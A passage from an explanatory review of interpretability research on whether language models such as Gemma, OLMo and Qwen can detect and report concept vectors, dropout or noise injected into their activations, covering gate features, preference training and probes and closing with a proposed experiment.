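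Singh and colleagues could test only open models, not Claude. They think training could probably teach a model to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts. They conclude that success in the original experiment doesn't show introspection, but not that models are incapable of it.

### From a disturbance to a "yes"

The best account of what happens between an injection and a report comes from a study of Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and traced the effects through later layers using transcoders, which re-express part of a layer's computation as many separate features, each of which tends to respond to something fairly specific.

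1. In a normal trial, "gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the answer toward "no". In ordinary text, many of these features are active just before or during a negative answer to a question.
2. An injection activates "evidence carriers" in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of these features, and each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in the direction it responds to. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal turns of phrase.
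3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates. The most important gate is most active when there is no injection. It becomes less active as an injection grows stronger, whether the experimenters add a vector or its exact opposite.
4. With the gates suppressed, the default "no" weakens and the model can say "yes".

To test this account, the researchers left the injection in place but reset the top gates to their activity in a normal trial. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into normal trials, Gemma reported an injection in up to 25.1% of the normal trials. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no clear effect, so an injection seems to work by suppressing "no" rather than by promoting "yes".

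Naming the injected concept depends largely on parts of the model other than the gates. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

The account is incomplete because no small group of evidence carriers has much effect by itself, and the role of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, remains unclear. Response bias is also possible. If the gates support "no" answers in general, an injection might weaken the model's "no" to many questions. Comparing the gates' activity when Gemma answers questions about injections and when it answers "no" equally firmly to other questions would help to settle this.

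### Preference training and the default "no"

Gemma's base model shows the gate pattern only weakly, and it can't distinguish trials with an injection from normal trials. It reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and in 42.3% of normal trials.

Macar and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training to find out which stage produces the ability to detect injections. Fine-tuning on example replies was not enough, but the ability appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to train a model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers then gave the version fine-tuned on example replies several kinds of further training. The table shows its detection rate minus its false positive rate, in percentage points.

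| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO on preference pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferred reply picked at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |

Comparing better replies with worse ones therefore seems to matter more than exposure to good ones. The subject of the replies matters less. Training only on pairs about mathematics gave +7.8, and training only on multilingual pairs gave +14.9.

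Preference training may only change the model's default answer, rather than create an ability to introspect. Suppose an injection moves the rate of "yes" answers toward 50%. A model that says "yes" in 80% of normal trials will say it less often after an injection, and one that never says "yes" will say it more often. Preference training could then change the difference in "yes" rates between injected and normal trials from negative to positive just by making "no" the default. This explanation requires OLMo to have said "yes" in more than half of normal trials before DPO. It also can't fully explain Gemma's results, because Gemma reported its best-detected concepts well over half the time.

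### A monitor or an alarm

Even a real detector may be no more than an alarm. Singh and colleagues' imaginary rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. Suppose activations normally have a size of 100 and the threshold is 120. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to an activation. Adding one of size 80 therefore gives

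√(100² + 80²) ≈ 128

and sets off the alarm. If the experimenter then shrinks the result back to 100, the alarm stays silent, although the activation now points about 39 degrees away from its original direction. An ordinary text that happened to produce an activation of size 125 would set it off by mistake.

Gemma's detector is more complicated than this. Macar and colleagues ruled out the size of the injected vector as an explanation of which concepts Gemma detects. A statistical model based on the activity of 4,500 later features predicted 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 31% for the best-known single direction. But complexity alone doesn't make the detector a monitor rather than an alarm. On Singh and colleagues' view, it would be a monitor if its signal stood for something about Gemma's own processing and other parts of Gemma used the signal that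 way.

The features give little sign that the model is monitoring itself. The gates are associated with negative answers, and the evidence carriers with particular subjects or expressions of surprise. None of these descriptions refers to the model's own processing. But they are only rough guides to what the features do, and a system could monitor itself using parts that also serve other purposes.

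### Dropout and noise

The meaning of a concept vector may influence a model's answer in ways unrelated to detection. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this by using disturbances without a meaning. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in an activation to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number. The researchers applied one or the other to a single sentence, throughout the layers of eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights each.

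When asked which of two sentences someone had disturbed, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%. Surprise probably doesn't explain this, because most models did not assign the disturbed sentence a lower probability than an undisturbed copy.

The models might also choose the disturbed sentence because it stands out, whatever the question. The experimenters tested this by asking questions such as which of two sentences was about animals, while disturbing one of them. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time, but the models were right more than 95% of the time over a wide range of disturbance strengths. This rules out a strong bias toward choosing the disturbed sentence. The test could miss a weaker bias, because the models were already sure which sentence was about animals, whereas they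 were less sure which one was disturbed. A question without a right answer, such as which sentence the researcher had written first, would be a better test.

The researchers did include such questions when they showed only one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The disturbances did not produce the same rise when the researchers asked whether a coin had landed on heads, which is good evidence against a general push toward "yes" or toward uncertainty.

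The experiment with dropout and noise doesn't rule out the threshold rule, because both disturbances make activations larger. If dropout removes a share p of an activation's numbers and divides the others by 1 − p, the activation's typical size grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − p), an increase of about 41% when p is one half. Noise also increases the size on average. Repeating the experiment with every disturbed activation restored to its original size would show how much the models depend on size.

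Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B could also say which disturbance they had received, dropout or noise, and they became better at this as either one grew stronger. When the labels were changed from "dropout" and "noise" to "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3 32B identified noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 other pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. When the prompt included labeled examples, both models learned less well if the labels were swapped. A detector of size alone can't explain why "jitter" goes with noise. But a noisy activation might directly make words like "jitter" more likely, as a volcano vector makes "volcano" more likely, without the model classifying its own state.

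Fornasiere and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of training, and their results complicate the role of preference training. The base model could already tell which sentence they had disturbed. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO then made it say "yes" less often, both about disturbances and about coin flips. The researchers conclude that DPO made the model's criterion for saying "yes" stricter without reducing its sensitivity. OLMo may have needed DPO to report concept injections because they are harder to detect, or because the yes-or-no question measured its default answer as well as its ability.

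### What a probe can read

If a model fails to report a disturbance, the information may be missing from its activations, or it may be there without reaching the answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, in which eight open models failed to report changes to their computation, used probes to check whether the information was there. Probes at the altered layer detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75% in Mistral 7B, and probes a few layers later made no errors on 48 test cases. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the two models' own answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

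Qwen's score is little evidence of its sensitivity, because Qwen answered that nothing had changed in every trial that could count. But its confidence in that answer tended to be lower when the experimenter had altered something (AUROC 0.647). Qwen may have had weak evidence of the change but too strict a criterion for reporting it. Or the alteration may have made all its answers less certain.

A change can be easy to read from activations long before a model can report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences. They altered the activations for one sentence by adding a vector four times the typical size of an activation, then asked the model which sentence it was. A probe read the activations just before the model answered.

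| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, so early in training the model could not do the task, although the probe could recover the information almost perfectly. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe reached 37.2%. In a related experiment with random weights and no question in the prompt, a probe could still identify the altered sentence better than chance 256 tokens after the end of the list (21.5%, compared with 10.9% without an injection). This trace disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, which shows that attention carries it forward.

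Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate a large disturbance without any broad ability to inspect its own computation, because the disturbance is easy to detect. That seems right, and it applies to earlier successes too. Rubin and colleagues estimate that when Llama 3.1 8B located altered sentences in Hahami and colleagues' test, the injections were about twice the typical size of an activation.

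Still, a readable trace doesn't count against introspection by itself, because any accurate report requires the information to be somewhere in the activations, however the model obtains it. The probe also learned from 288 labeled trials, while the model had none. Training connected the trace to the words of the question, but a probe can't show whether that connection represents anything about the model. The connection was also unreliable. With injections at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released base model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, while the probe's fell only to 83.1%.

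### Models trained to report injections

Experimenters can also train models to report injections, but the results show what training can produce rather than what the models could already do. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 other concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false positives, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time.

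What a model learns to detect depends on what its training rewards. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models reported new concept vectors but almost never random vectors of the same size. The researchers conclude that the models learned to recognize certain directions, not anomalies in general. But one-eighth of the injection training consisted of random vectors that the models had to ignore, so the training discouraged a general detector. By contrast, the fine-tuned model in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* learned to report random directions because its training taught it to.

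Training on one task may also transfer only weakly to another. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* taught a Llama model with 1 billion weights to find an altered sentence among ten, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training with random noise instead of concept vectors raised it only to 14.9%. On an untrained task, choosing the more strongly altered of two sentences, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model was perfect at its best combination of layer and strength, so it may have learned something that works only in some conditions.

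Macar and colleagues argue that their training mostly brought out an ability Gemma already had. Adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations at one layer raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false positives. One vector has little capacity to implement a new mechanism, and this one helped detect injections at many layers, including later ones. This makes it more likely that Gemma already had usable evidence of the injections. It doesn't show that the evidence was a representation of Gemma's own state, because a vector that made the alarm more sensitive would have had the same effect.

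### Whether an alarm is a modest form of introspection

A model's report of an injection may count as introspection because it depends on something that a reader of the text can't see. In the injection trials, the text is the same whether or not the experimenter disturbs the activations. People's awareness of their own states can also be vague. Someone who feels faint can correctly say that something is wrong without knowing whether the cause is hunger or a fever, and we would normally accept that as a report about themselves. By the same standard, a model that confuses an injection with a manipulated prompt is wrong about the cause but could still be aware of the effect.

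The definition of introspection in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* would make it easy to argue that the model introspects here. It requires one part of the model to use information about what another part is doing, and the report to be about the change, not just an effect of it. A learned association is enough to qualify, so Gemma's gates, which combine evidence from many earlier features, could well do so.

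The objection is that this standard lets in too much. Every layer of a language model uses the results of earlier layers, and the threshold rule also summarizes a state and reports on it. The comparison with feeling faint assumes what is in dispute, because a person who feels faint can not only say so but also sit down, put off driving or trust their judgment less. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed toward wrong answers into five of their trained models and into the original versions. The trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning may have made them easier to push for other reasons, but detecting the vectors evidently didn't protect them.

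The two sides should therefore disagree about what happens outside the report. An experiment on Gemma could test this.

1. Ask trivia questions and disturb the activations during half of them, strongly enough to cause some wrong answers. Keep the size of the activations unchanged, so that a simple threshold can't detect the disturbance.
2. Ask for the model's confidence in each answer without mentioning injections. In separate runs, ask whether anything altered its processing.
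3. Find the features that control the report, as Macar and colleagues did, and reset them to their normal activity while leaving the disturbance in place. As a comparison, reset the same number of other features.

A fall in confidence alone would not favor introspection, because a disturbance can directly make an answer less certain. The predictions differ at the third step. If the signal is only an alarm connected to questions about injections, resetting it should stop the reports without changing confidence. If the model uses the signal as information about its own processing, resetting it should also raise confidence, making the model overconfident in the answers that the disturbance had made less accurate.
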